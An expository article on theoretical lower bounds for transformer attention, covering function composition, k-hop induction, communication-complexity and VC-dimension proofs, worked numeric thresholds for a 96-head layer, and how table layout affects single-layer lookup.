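# Lower bounds on function composition and multi-hop lookup in transformer attention

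## Attention layers, lookup tasks and the counting of bits

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a mixture of information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model today is a transformer. Theorists have since tried to establish what a transformer of given dimensions cannot do, whatever its parameter values. Much of that work concerns chained lookup, where the result of one lookup determines what to look up next.

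Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, start from a prompt stating that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. To answer "when was Chopin's father born?" a model has to find the first fact, take a name from it, and use that name to find the second. It could first write "Chopin's father was Nicolas" and then read that back; such intermediate tokens are called chain of thought. The task is harder when the model must answer in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers that yields one token. Both lookups then have to happen inside the layers. Each layer can move only a limited number of bits from one position to another, and most of the theorems come from counting those bits.

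### Inside one layer

A transformer represents the token at position i as a list of numbers, a vector xᵢ. An attention head has three matrices of learned numbers, Q, K and V, and multiplies every position's vector by each of them. The products are the query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, the key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and the value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The output of the head at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ · kₜ).

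Attention takes the dot product of the query at i with every key, exponentiates these scores to make them positive, divides them by their total so that they add up to one, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. The exponentiation and division together are the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues also divided each score by the square root of the keys' dimension, which helps training. Theorists usually drop this factor, since scaling Q or K has the same effect.

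An average can serve as a lookup if one position has nearly all the weight. Suppose that one position out of 1,000 holds the wanted fact, and that its score is higher by 10 than all the others, which are equal. Its weight is then 1/(1 + 999e⁻¹⁰), or about 96 per cent. With a gap of 20, the other 999 positions share about two millionths of the weight, and the head returns approximately the value at the matching position. The gap needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. However, the query qᵢ must depend only on xᵢ, which is what position i already holds when the layer begins, and much of the theory relies on this condition.

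A layer consists of several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, followed by a position-wise network, a small neural network that processes the heads' output at each position separately. The base transformer model of 2017 had eight heads per layer, each outputting 64 numbers per position. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a query in the second layer can depend on what the first layer retrieved.

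Language models that generate text also have a causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the formula, the sums over j and t stop at i. In code, programmers set the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The mask matters a great deal for questions about a prompt because, if the facts come first and the question last, the vectors at the positions of the facts do not depend on the question.

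### Free computation and limited traffic

Position-wise networks in real transformers are simple. The 2017 design uses two linear maps and replaces negative numbers with zero between them. The literature on lower bounds replaces this network with an arbitrary function. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, state explicitly that they place no limit on computation at a single position, including the computation of queries, keys and values, and restrict only how different positions interact. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, also allow an arbitrary function after every attention layer. They note that this covers several design choices, including positional encodings (numbers that mark where a token stands) and layer normalisation.

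Because the convention allows any function at each position, a proof that a model fails at a task applies to every network an engineer could build. A proof that some transformer succeeds is weaker evidence about real networks, since it may rely on a function that no network of reasonable width computes or that training never finds. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked the predictions of seven theories of transformers against small trained models and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy, and theories with free local computation wrongly predicted success on many tasks. A theory can also be right that a task is hard but wrong about why. On parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the small models could not fit their training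 data, which suggests a failure of optimisation rather than the limit on expressive power that several of the theories cite.

Since computation is unlimited, the relevant measure is the number of bits that attention delivers to each position. A head delivers d numbers, so H heads deliver Hdp bits if each number has p bits. From here on, the size of the model means this product. Eight heads of dimension 64 with 16-bit numbers deliver 8,192 bits per position per layer, whatever the length of the input. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) count a transformer as using p bits of precision if rounding its embeddings and head outputs to p bits would not change its behaviour.

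The totals differ slightly between proofs because of the softmax denominator. To pass on the contribution of one part of the input to the average, someone who knows only that part has to send both the weighted sum of the values (d numbers) and the sum of the weights (one more). Peng and colleagues therefore count H(d + 1)p bits, which Chen and colleagues round up to 2Hdp, though the difference doesn't matter. This measure of size excludes the number of layers, which the theorems treat as a separate resource.

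Sanford and colleagues note that with vectors as long as the input, one layer could gather the entire input at a single position, where the unrestricted position-wise function could compute the answer. Lower bounds in this setting therefore always state a minimum size. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, instead remove the position-wise network, allow unlimited dimension and precision, and count only heads. In their model, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

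Most of the theorems are about how model size must grow with the input length n, with one model for each n. A model is small if its size grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Chen and colleagues call a model large if its size is at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. A model with one head, a fixed dimension and about log n bits of precision is therefore small. The usual precision is log n bits because it takes that many to identify one of n positions.

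These words do not classify existing models. A size of (log₂ n)¹⁰ counts as small and a size of n^0.01 as large, yet at a million tokens the first is about ten trillion and the second a little over one. The order reverses only at lengths that no computer will ever hold. Learning anything about a particular model requires an inequality with explicit constants, which some of the theorems provide. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result on composition applies only when the tables in the prompt are large compared with the dimensions of the layer.

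### Composition and hopping

The Chopin question is an instance of function composition, the task of computing f(g(x)) from tables for two functions f and g and an input x. Here g is "father of", f is "birthday of" and x is Frédéric Chopin. In the version that Peng and colleagues analyse, the prompt first lists g in plain sentences (the mother of John is Helen, and so on for everyone in the table), then lists f (Helen is a doctor), and ends with a query such as "what is the profession of John's mother?". The model gives its output at a single token, the answer position, which here is the token "John" in the query. Any information the model uses from the two tables must reach that position by the last layer. The number of tokens is a small multiple of the number of table entries, so n can stand for either in statements about growth. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer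 fails at this task once the tables are too large for the layer's size.

In k-fold composition, the task is to apply k tables one after another to an input x, which gives fₖ(…f₂(f₁(x))…). The tables may all be the same. For example, the genealogy that opens the Gospel of Matthew is a single table of fathers and sons, and finding someone's great-grandfather means applying it three times.

The other main task comes from the study of trained models. Elhage and colleagues coined the term "induction head" in 2021 for a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern: if the current token is A, and the previous A had a B after it, predict B. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit transformer constructions, treats this as a function from strings to strings. Sanford and colleagues made a chain out of it, which they call k-hop induction. One hop consists of finding the last earlier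 occurrence of the current token and moving to the token right after it; k-hop induction is the task of making k hops and reporting the token on which the last one lands. Their example is the string baebcabebdea:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The final a is in position 12. The previous a is in position 6 and is followed by b in position 7, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from position 7, not from the end of the string, so it ignores the b in position 9, which is followed by d. The last b before position 7 is in position 4 and is followed by c in position 5, so two hops give c. A third hop would need a c before position 5. There is none, so the correct output is a special symbol for "nothing found".

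Hopping and composition are closely related, because a list of pairs is a table of a function's values. In the string "Nicolas 1771 Frédéric Nicolas Frédéric", one hop from the last token leads to the second "Nicolas", and another leads to "1771", which is f(g(x)). The order of the pairs matters because hops only go backwards. The pair for the second lookup must appear earlier in the string than the pair for the first, so in "Frédéric Nicolas Nicolas 1771 Frédéric" the second hop fails. Function composition itself does not require a particular order, and Peng and colleagues remark that their proof does not depend on one. Order matters again with a causal mask and several layers, and Chen and colleagues place the table needed last at the front of the prompt.

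### Alice, Bob and the INDEX problem

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something that depends on a whole input when each of them holds only part of it. The people, traditionally called Alice and Bob, may compute for as long as they like, and only the bits they exchange count. Theorists likewise allow a transformer's position-wise networks unlimited computation, which is why results about Alice and Bob carry over to transformers so directly.

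The basic example is the INDEX problem. Alice holds a string of r bits, and Bob holds a position i between 1 and r. Without knowing i, Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at position i of her string. She can send the whole string, which takes r bits, and no shorter message is enough. The proof is a pigeonhole argument. Roughgarden (2015) writes it out for a close relative of INDEX in his lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*.

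Suppose that Alice never sends more than r − 1 bits. Counting the empty message, she has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(r−1) = 2^r − 1 possible messages, but she may hold any of 2^r strings, so she must send the same message for two different strings. These strings differ at some position i. If Bob holds this i, he receives the same message in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the two strings. With r = 3, for instance, there are eight strings but only seven messages of at most two bits.

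Roughgarden also proves that the message must still have a length proportional to r even if Alice and Bob share random coin tosses and Bob need only be right two times out of three on every input. They need far fewer bits if Bob speaks first. He sends i, which takes about log₂ r bits, and Alice replies with the one bit he wants. For a string of a million bits, this takes 21 bits instead of a million. INDEX is therefore hard only because Alice must send her message before she knows which bit Bob needs.

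To apply this to a transformer, suppose that a one-layer model answers some lookup question correctly on every input. Divide the tokens between Alice and Bob so that Bob has the answer position. Alice computes her tokens' contribution to the average at that position and sends it to Bob, who adds the contribution of his own tokens, applies the position-wise function and reads off the answer. Alice's message is about Hdp bits long. If a correct answer would also solve INDEX for a string of r bits, then the size of the model must be at least r divided by a small constant. Alice needs the query at the answer position to compute her weights, so the proofs use inputs in which both of them know that token. Roughgarden applies the same two steps to algorithms that read a stream of data, showing that an algorithm with little memory would yield a short message and that no message that short can work.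 Lower bounds of this kind are unconditional because they do not rely on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

A single layer can reasonably be compared to a single message, but a model that writes tokens and reads them back is more like a conversation. The standard hard problem for conversations is pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a table that maps every number from 1 to n to a number in the same range. Starting with 1, they look up the number in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's, and keep alternating for k steps. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a walk between two columns of n points, with one arrow leaving each point for the opposite column. Alice sees only the arrows that leave the left column, and Bob sees only those that leave the right. This is k-fold composition, as described above, with the tables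 split between two people.

Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced the problem in 1982. The obvious method is for Alice and Bob to take turns. If Alice's table sends 1 to 3, she announces 3; Bob looks up 3 in his own table and announces the result. After k such messages they have the answer, having sent about k log₂ n bits in total. The known limits on chain of thought for a one-layer model rest on how many bits Alice and Bob must send if they use fewer than k messages.

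## Why one attention layer cannot compose two functions

Suppose that a prompt lists two tables, g and f, with n entries each, and then asks for f(g(x)). Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer with H heads of dimension d and p bits of precision cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log n.

All logarithms are base 2. The left side is the size of the layer, with one extra number per head for the softmax denominator, and the right side is the number of bits needed to write down f. The theorem also shows that, over random tables, the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least R/(3n log n), where R = n log n − H(d + 1)p.

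The proof starts with a puzzle about three people and their messages, which does not involve neural networks. It then shows that if an attention layer could compose functions, the three people could use it to solve the puzzle with a message shorter than the puzzle requires.

### Faye, Grace and Xavier

Faye, Grace and Xavier all know the starting point x, but only Faye knows the table f and only Grace knows the table g. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other and he cannot reply. Xavier must then name f(g(x)). Grace may send any number of bits, so the only question is how many Faye has to send.

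Grace's best message is g(x). Xavier then knows which entry of f he needs, but he can't tell Faye. This is the INDEX problem with longer entries. Faye plays the role of Alice, holding n entries of log n bits each instead of a string of single bits, and g(x) is the position that Alice doesn't know. If Faye knew g(x), she could send only that entry, which takes log n bits. Knowing x wouldn't help her, because g can map x to any of the n entries.

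The pigeonhole argument for INDEX also applies here. Faye's table is one of nⁿ possible tables, since each of its n entries can take n values, and a message of B bits can take only 2^B forms. If B is less than n log n, Faye must send the same message for two different tables. When Grace's table sends x to an entry where those two tables differ, Xavier must be wrong for one of them. With n = 4, there are 256 tables but only 128 seven-bit messages, so Faye needs eight bits.

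### How the softmax splits

Now suppose that some attention layer always composes correctly. The three people write a prompt together: Faye supplies the tokens that describe f, Grace those that describe g, and Xavier the query. They then work out what the layer would output at the answer position t. For each head this is the weighted average

y = Σⱼ rⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ rⱼ, where rⱼ = exp(qₜ · kⱼ).

Apart from the query vector qₜ, each term in these sums depends on one token only. The terms can therefore be grouped by the person who supplied the token:

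y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

Here F is the sum of rⱼvⱼ over Faye's tokens, and F′ is the sum of their weights rⱼ. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute both F and F′ by herself. F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so she sends (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p bits in all. Grace sends G and G′. Xavier adds his own terms, divides, applies the position-wise function to the results from all the heads, and obtains f(g(x)). If H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, Faye has sent fewer bits than the pigeonhole argument requires, so no such layer exists.

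Faye needs qₜ to compute her weights, and she has it in both versions of the paper. In the preprint, the answer position is the token that names x, which she knows. In the version published at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling, Peng and colleagues moved the answer to the question mark or an end-of-sequence token, where qₜ is the same for every question. qₜ does not depend on g(x) in either version, but the layer would need g(x) to give the right entry of f a large weight. A head therefore has to compress all of f into d + 1 numbers before g(x) has determined which entry is needed.

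The table g matters only because it hides from Faye which entry Xavier will want. Peng and colleagues remark that the same reasoning can also rule out a single lookup if the question is worded so that the answer position does not hold the item to look up. The argument covers every choice of Q, K and V, so training makes no difference. It does require that the sums can be regrouped freely. Peng and colleagues suggest that a non-commutative or non-associative replacement for the softmax might therefore escape the proof, but they add that this would not guarantee better performance.

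The figure n log n also assumes that f can be any table with n possible values per entry. If every entry is the same, Faye needs very few bits. Peng and colleagues point out that, in general, the entropy of f (the average number of bits needed to specify it) replaces n log n. A table that assigns one of 20 professions to each of n people takes only about 4.3n bits, so a layer can handle more people than the n log n formula suggests.

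### How often the layer must be wrong

The pigeonhole argument proves only that at least one of a great many questions is answered wrongly. To bound the error rate, Peng and colleagues choose f and g uniformly at random. For a fixed x, the index of the entry of f that Xavier needs, i\* = g(x), is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to n. Faye's message, Π, has n log n − R bits.

The argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B. A vertical bar marks what one knows already. The quantity of interest is how much Faye's message tells Xavier about the entry he needs:

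I(Π; f(i\*) | i\*) = (1/n) Σᵢ I(Π; f(i))

≤ (1/n) Σᵢ I(Π; f(i) | f(1), …, f(i − 1))

= (1/n) I(Π; f(1), …, f(n))

≤ (n log n − R)/n = log n − R/n.

The first line averages over the n equally likely values of i\*, and it relies on Faye's message being independent of i\*. The inequality on the second line holds because the entries of f are independent, so someone who already knows the earlier entries learns at least as much about f(i) from the message as someone who does not. The third line applies the chain rule for mutual information. The information the message gives about entry 1, plus the information about entry 2 given entry 1, and so on up to entry n, equals the information about the whole table. The last line holds because a message cannot carry more information than it has bits.

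In both the preprint and the published version, the third line of the derivation has a misprinted summation sign in front of I(Π; f(1), …, f(n)). The chain rule has already reduced the sum to this single term, so summing again would make the line n times too large and the final bound would no longer follow. The derivation is correct without the extra summation sign.

The entry that Xavier needs contains log n bits of information, and the message gives him at most log n − R/n of them on average. He is therefore left with at least R/n bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality turns this into a statement about his probability of error, δ:

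h(δ) + δ log n ≥ R/n,

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) is the uncertainty, at most one bit, about whether an event of probability δ happens. To see why this is true, imagine correcting Xavier's guess for him. One first has to tell him whether he is right, which takes h(δ) bits on average, and then, with probability δ, to give him the correct entry, which takes at most log n bits. If the two together came to less than R/n, he could not have been R/n bits short.

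Peng and colleagues go from here to δ ≥ R/(3n log n) without intermediate steps. One way to fill them in is to use the bound h(δ) ≤ δ log(e/δ). If δ were exactly R/(3n log n), then δ log n would be R/(3n), a third of the R/n that the inequality requires. The term h(δ) would add at most the other two thirds as long as e/δ ≤ n², which holds whenever R is at least one bit and n is at least 45. Any smaller δ would make the left side less than R/n.

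The bound is close to the best possible for the three-person puzzle. Peng and colleagues give a simple strategy in which Faye sends as many complete entries of f as fit in her message. Xavier then errs only if he needs an entry she left out, which happens with probability about R/(n log n), three times the lower bound.

### A layer with 96 heads

For a layer with 96 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, Faye's message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. A table of n entries takes more bits than that once n reaches about 14,350. The theorem gives no bound for shorter tables. At 14,350 entries, R is about 12 bits, which guarantees only one error in 50,000 questions. The guaranteed error rises quickly as n grows further.

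| Entries per table | Bits in f | Error by R/(3n log n) | Error by solving Fano's inequality | Error if Faye sends whole entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 208,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 286,000 | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| 28,700 | 425,000 | 18% | 47% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 1.66 million | 29% | 84% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 million | 33% | 98% | 99% |

At 28,700 entries, twice the starting point, the published formula guarantees an error of at least about 18 per cent. It can never guarantee more than a third, however long the tables are, because R is always less than n log n. This ceiling comes from simplifying Fano's inequality. Solving the inequality numerically for δ gives much larger values, close to the error of Faye's simple strategy. For tables of 28,700 entries, the lowest error that Faye and Xavier could reach with 198,144 bits is therefore between 47 and 53 per cent.

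A real attention layer probably does worse than Faye could. The lemma about the three people allows any code, but in the layer a person's message is a pair of weighted sums. Peng and colleagues call this a very poor way to encode a table from which someone must later recover a single entry. They consider it an open problem to develop a communication complexity for people with limited powers of computation. Until someone does, we know only that failure is certain once the table reaches 14,350 entries, and a trained layer might fail on far shorter tables.

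Two tables of 14,350 entries each make a prompt of 28,700 sentences, and the tables must be even longer for the bound to apply if f has few possible values. With 20 professions, the bound does not apply to the same layer until there are about 45,800 people. The threshold is still much lower than Peng's explanation in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) implies. Peng compared the domain size with the layer's total number of parameters. If the vectors entering this layer have 96 × 128 = 12,288 coordinates, its query, key and value matrices alone contain about 450 million parameters. The theorem instead compares the tables with the 198,144 bits that reach the answer position, so adding parameters without increasing those bits does not help.

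### Unlimited precision

The threshold depends on p. With 32-bit numbers, the theorem would rule out the layer above only beyond about 26,900 entries. With unlimited precision it rules out no layer, because a number with enough digits can hold an entire table, with the first entry in the first few digits, the second in the next few, and so on. A weighted sum can produce such a number, so Faye's message could contain all of f even if d were 1.

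Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved that one layer still fails at composition in this setting if the network that processes the head's output is not too large. The proof replaces bit counting with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from learning theory of how varied a collection of yes/no functions is. A collection shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label the points with 0 and 1, some function in the collection gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters.

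For example, the collection of functions on the number line that output 1 above some threshold and 0 elsewhere has VC dimension 1. These functions shatter any single point, since the threshold can go on either side of that point, but they cannot shatter a pair, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger.

Kozachinskiy uses a single table φ from {1, …, n} to itself, written with one token per entry, and asks only whether φ(φ(1)) equals 1. The proof needs only the tables in which the first entry, a = φ(1), is any number from 2 to n and every other entry, bⱼ = φ(j), is 1 or 2. The answer is then "yes" exactly when bₐ = 1. This is the INDEX problem again, with b₂, …, bₙ as the string and a as the position.

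As before, the head's output splits according to where the tokens come from:

y = (u + v) / (s + t).

The vector u and the number s come from the first token and depend only on a, while the vector v and the number t come from all the other tokens and depend only on the string b. The output network N receives y and the initial vector at the answer position, and the model answers "yes" if N returns a positive number.

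Next, we treat (u, s) as an input and (v, t) as adjustable parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a yes/no function of (u, s). We can bound the VC dimension of the collection of all these functions in two ways, and the two bounds contradict each other.

For the upper bound, the collection has d + 1 real parameters, and the steps in evaluating one of its functions are d + 1 additions, a division, and the additions, multiplications and comparisons inside N. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of such a collection is at most polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of steps. The softmax exponentials do not count as steps because they are already included in u, v, s and t, which are given real numbers in this argument. The bound does not depend on how many digits these numbers have. If d and the size of N both grow more slowly than any fixed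 power of n, so does the VC dimension.

The VC dimension is at least n − 1, because the collection has to shatter the n − 1 points (u, s) given by a = 2, 3, …, n. Take n = 4, and suppose the three points need the labels "yes, no, yes". Set b₂ = 1, b₃ = 2 and b₄ = 1, and let the head compute v and t from this string. A model that composes correctly must then answer "yes" for a = 2, "no" for a = 3 and "yes" for a = 4. The same construction works for every labelling and every n. Since n − 1 eventually exceeds anything that grows more slowly than every power of n, no such model exists, and either the dimension d or the output network has to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

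Kozachinskiy allows any precision but assumes that the output network consists of a few ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Some limit on the network is necessary because, if the softmax can encode the whole input in the digits of one number, a large enough network can read those digits and compute any function. Peng and colleagues instead limit the precision and allow any function after the heads. Neither theorem implies the other. Models that run on 16-bit numbers already satisfy the precision limit, so in practice Kozachinskiy's theorem mainly rules out higher precision as a remedy. It also gives no explicit constants for calculating a threshold like 14,350.

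Precision does matter for some other tasks, such as Kozachinskiy's example of recognising palindromes. With unlimited precision, one head can compute a number proportional to the difference between the first and last bits, plus a tenth of the difference between the second and second-to-last, and so on. This number is zero only for a palindrome, and a network of constant size can check whether it is zero. With few bits of precision, one can show by counting bits that the task requires a large dimension. The VC argument cannot give a lower bound here. If one half of the string is the input and the other half is the parameter, each parameter gives "yes" for exactly one input, so no two inputs can both have the label "yes" and the VC dimension is 1.

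In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) extend the method to layers with many heads. They use the splitting VC dimension of a yes/no function. Each way of dividing the function's input positions into two groups, one serving as input and the other as parameters, gives a collection of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. The splitting VC dimension is the largest VC dimension of any such collection. Their example is the four-bit function (x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄), where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are the input and x₂ and x₄ are the parameters. The function returns x₄ when (x₁, x₃) is (0, 1) and x₂ when it is (1, 0). The four parameter settings therefore give these two inputs all four possible pairs of labels, so the dimension is at least 2. It cannot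 be 3, because three points would need at least two of the bits as input, leaving at most two as parameters, and two bits have only four settings, too few for eight labellings. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that in any one-layer transformer that computes a function, the largest of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the size of the output network must be at least some fixed power of that function's splitting VC dimension. For composition this dimension is at least n − 1, by the argument above.

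### One head and seven tokens

If one removes the output network altogether, a single head fails at composition on very short strings, whatever its dimension and precision. Rajaraman and colleagues derive this from their result on parity by writing a parity question as a chain of hops. For two hops the construction gives strings of seven tokens:

| String | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|
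| a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The first four tokens are a table f that assigns 0 and 1 to the letters a and b. The next two are a table g with one entry, and the last token is the query. The model outputs 0 or 1, whichever has the higher score at the last position. With one head, the difference between the two scores is a fraction with a positive denominator, so the sign of the numerator determines the output. Each token contributes one term to the numerator, and each term depends on f alone, on g alone, or on neither.

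Write S(0, a) for the numerator when f sends a to 0 and g points to a, and likewise for the other three cases. Since S is a sum of a part that depends on f and a part that depends on g,

S(0, a) + S(1, b) = S(0, b) + S(1, a).

The correct answer is 0 in both cases on the left and 1 in both cases on the right. A correct model would therefore make the left side at least zero and the right side negative, which is impossible. For k heads, multiplying out the k denominators gives terms that each involve at most k of the bits that define the string. The same cancellation then shows that k heads cannot make k + 1 hops.

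This proof is the simplest of the three and the only one that doesn't restrict d or p, but it establishes less about composition. For two hops, it rules out one head and leaves open whether two are enough. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the known constructions use a number of heads exponential in the number of hops. A position-wise network after the head would also remove the obstacle for strings this short, since it could tell the four cases apart. The other two proofs hold even with such a network because they use longer tables.

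### Models with many layers

Peng and colleagues write that their results on composition break down for multiple layers, and large language models have scores of layers, as Quanta Magazine pointed out in its account of the theorem. "It's not easy to extend our proof," Peng told the magazine. The researchers suspected that deeper models have the same weakness, but they supported this only with a handful of wrong answers from chatbots, which they call anecdotal, and a separate argument about memory that depends on an unproven conjecture.

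The proof does not extend to a second layer because it requires that the query vector qₜ not depend on g(x). This holds in the first layer, but by the second, g(x) may already have been copied to the answer position. To compute her weights for the second layer, Faye would have to learn g(x), and once she knows it she can send Xavier the single entry he needs. The puzzle then takes about log n bits from Faye instead of n log n, so there is no contradiction.

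Kozachinskiy and colleagues state that two layers can solve function composition, and a rough construction does so with one head of dimension 15 in each layer. Suppose that each table entry is one token, that the answer position holds x, and that the tables for f and g have 15,000 entries each. Fourteen bits are enough to number the entries in a table. Let each key consist of these bits, written as +1 and −1, and a fifteenth number that marks whether the entry belongs to f or g. The matching key then has a dot product of 15 with the query, and every other key has at most 13. Multiplying the queries by ten widens this gap to 20, so the other 29,999 entries together receive less than a ten-thousandth of the weight. The first layer looks up x in g, the position-wise function rounds the result to exact bits, and the second layer looks up that result in f. A single layer with 96 heads of dimension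 128 must make errors on the same tables.

For a deep model, the theorem implies only that, if the tables are long enough, the lookup in f has to happen in a later layer than the lookup in g. A model with dozens of layers has room for that, so the theorem is no reason to expect it to fail on the question about Chopin's father, where the prompt contains two facts. The theorem also does not apply if the model writes down g(x) before it answers, although Peng and colleagues proved a separate bound on how many written steps a single layer needs for long chains.

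A proof for several layers needs a task with more sequential lookups than the layers can perform, and it must account for information that earlier layers have already mixed between Faye's tokens and Grace's. Chen and colleagues, including Peng, found such a task later in 2024. Their task chains several tables, and in most steps the model must combine the previous result with a new part of the query to know which entry to read. The query comes last in the prompt, so under a causal mask the tokens that describe the tables cannot attend to it.

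## Which single lookups one layer can and cannot do

In the composition proof, the table g served only to keep Faye from knowing which entry Xavier would want. A question can do the same without a second table. Peng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?", where the model must answer at the last token. That token is a question mark, so its first-layer query vector is the same whether the question is about Einstein or Marie Curie. Faye, who holds the list, again has to send a message from which Xavier could recover any entry. If every birthplace is one of 1,000 cities, an entry takes about 10 bits. The 96-head layer discussed above delivers 198,144 bits, so it must make mistakes once the list has more than about 19,900 people.

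One layer can fail at even a single lookup, depending on what each token holds when the layer begins. An attention score compares the vector at the answer position with the vector at one other position. For a head to pick out Einstein's birthplace, the answer position must already hold "Einstein", and the position that holds "Ulm" must also hold "Einstein". Ordinary English meets neither condition, because the last token is a question mark and "Einstein was born in Ulm" puts the name and the city in different tokens. Theorists have studied the two conditions separately.

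### A name and its entry in different tokens

In one-hop induction, the last token holds exactly what the model has to look for. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer nevertheless fails at it unless its size grows in proportion to the length of the input. Their proof turns the INDEX problem into a string of the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice holds r bits and Bob holds a position i. Together they write r pairs of tokens and a final question mark. The right-hand token of each pair is one of Alice's bits. Bob supplies the left-hand tokens, which are ? in pair i and 0 in all the others. If Alice holds 1011 and Bob holds 3, the string is

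0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The only earlier question mark is in the third pair, and the token after it is 1, Alice's third bit. A model that always makes one hop correctly therefore solves INDEX.

Alice's tokens now alternate with Bob's, but the terms of the softmax can still be regrouped by owner. Both know that the last token is a question mark, so Alice can compute the weights of her own tokens. Peng and colleagues assumed that p bits are enough for each sum she sends. Sanford and colleagues check this, since a sum of exponentials may be enormous. In their version, Alice sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of her total weight. If she rounds both to within 2^(−3p), Bob's result is off by at most 2^(−p), which is too little to change the answer of a model with p bits of precision. Her message has at most a constant times Hdp bits and needs at least r = (n − 1)/2, so Hdp must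 grow at least linearly with n.

The marker is easy to find, because a head can give the earlier question mark a high score. But that position holds only a question mark and its place in the string. The bit is in the next token, whose vector is the same whether or not a marker precedes it. In a two-layer model, the first layer can copy each token into the next position, so the model needs only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about log n bits of precision. Sanford and colleagues point out that a one-layer model must be exponentially larger. They also cite 2023 experiments by Alberto Bietti and others, who trained two-layer transformers on the task but had difficulty training one-layer models.

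Each pair of tokens carries only one of Alice's bits, so the bound applies only to very long strings. For the layer with 96 heads, Hdp is 196,608, so the bound cannot apply to strings shorter than about 393,000 tokens. Pairs that carry more information give a stronger bound.

### Five ways to write the same table

Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, also kept the name in the last token, but varied how the prompt presents the table. In their task, the names and the entries are both numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the model must give the entry for one name. (Computer scientists usually call the two parts of such a record the key and the value, words that attention uses for something else.) Suppose that the entries for 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0 and 1, and that the question is about 2. The right answer is 1 in every row:

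| Layout | Prompt | Size one layer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entries only, in order | 2 0 1 2 | about log n |
| Name and entry in one token, in order | (0,2) (1,0) (2,1) 2 | about log n |
| Name and entry in one token, shuffled | (1,0) (2,1) (0,2) 2 | about log n |
| Name before entry, in order | 0 2 1 0 2 1 2 | about log n |
| Name before entry, shuffled | 1 0 2 1 0 2 2 | about n log n |

One layer can handle names and entries in separate tokens as long as the names come in order, because an entry's position then identifies its name. A head can ignore the written names and compare the question with the position numbers. An entry's token lacks any link to its name only when the names are both separate and shuffled.

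For the four easy layouts, Strobl and colleagues use one head of dimension 4. They represent each number k by the point at angle 2πk/n on a circle, which takes two coordinates for the name and two for the entry. The dot product of two such points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when the numbers are equal. But neighbouring numbers score almost as high, about 0.99998 when n = 1,000. The construction therefore uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. Imitating this with a softmax would require multiplying the scores by about half a million to get a gap of 10 between neighbours. A 2026 revision of the paper adds coordinates in which the points go around the circle faster. With 1,000 numbers, a second pair at 88 times the speed widens the smallest gap several hundredfold. In tests on dictionaries of 100 names, the revised construction gave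 perfect answers with much less scaling.

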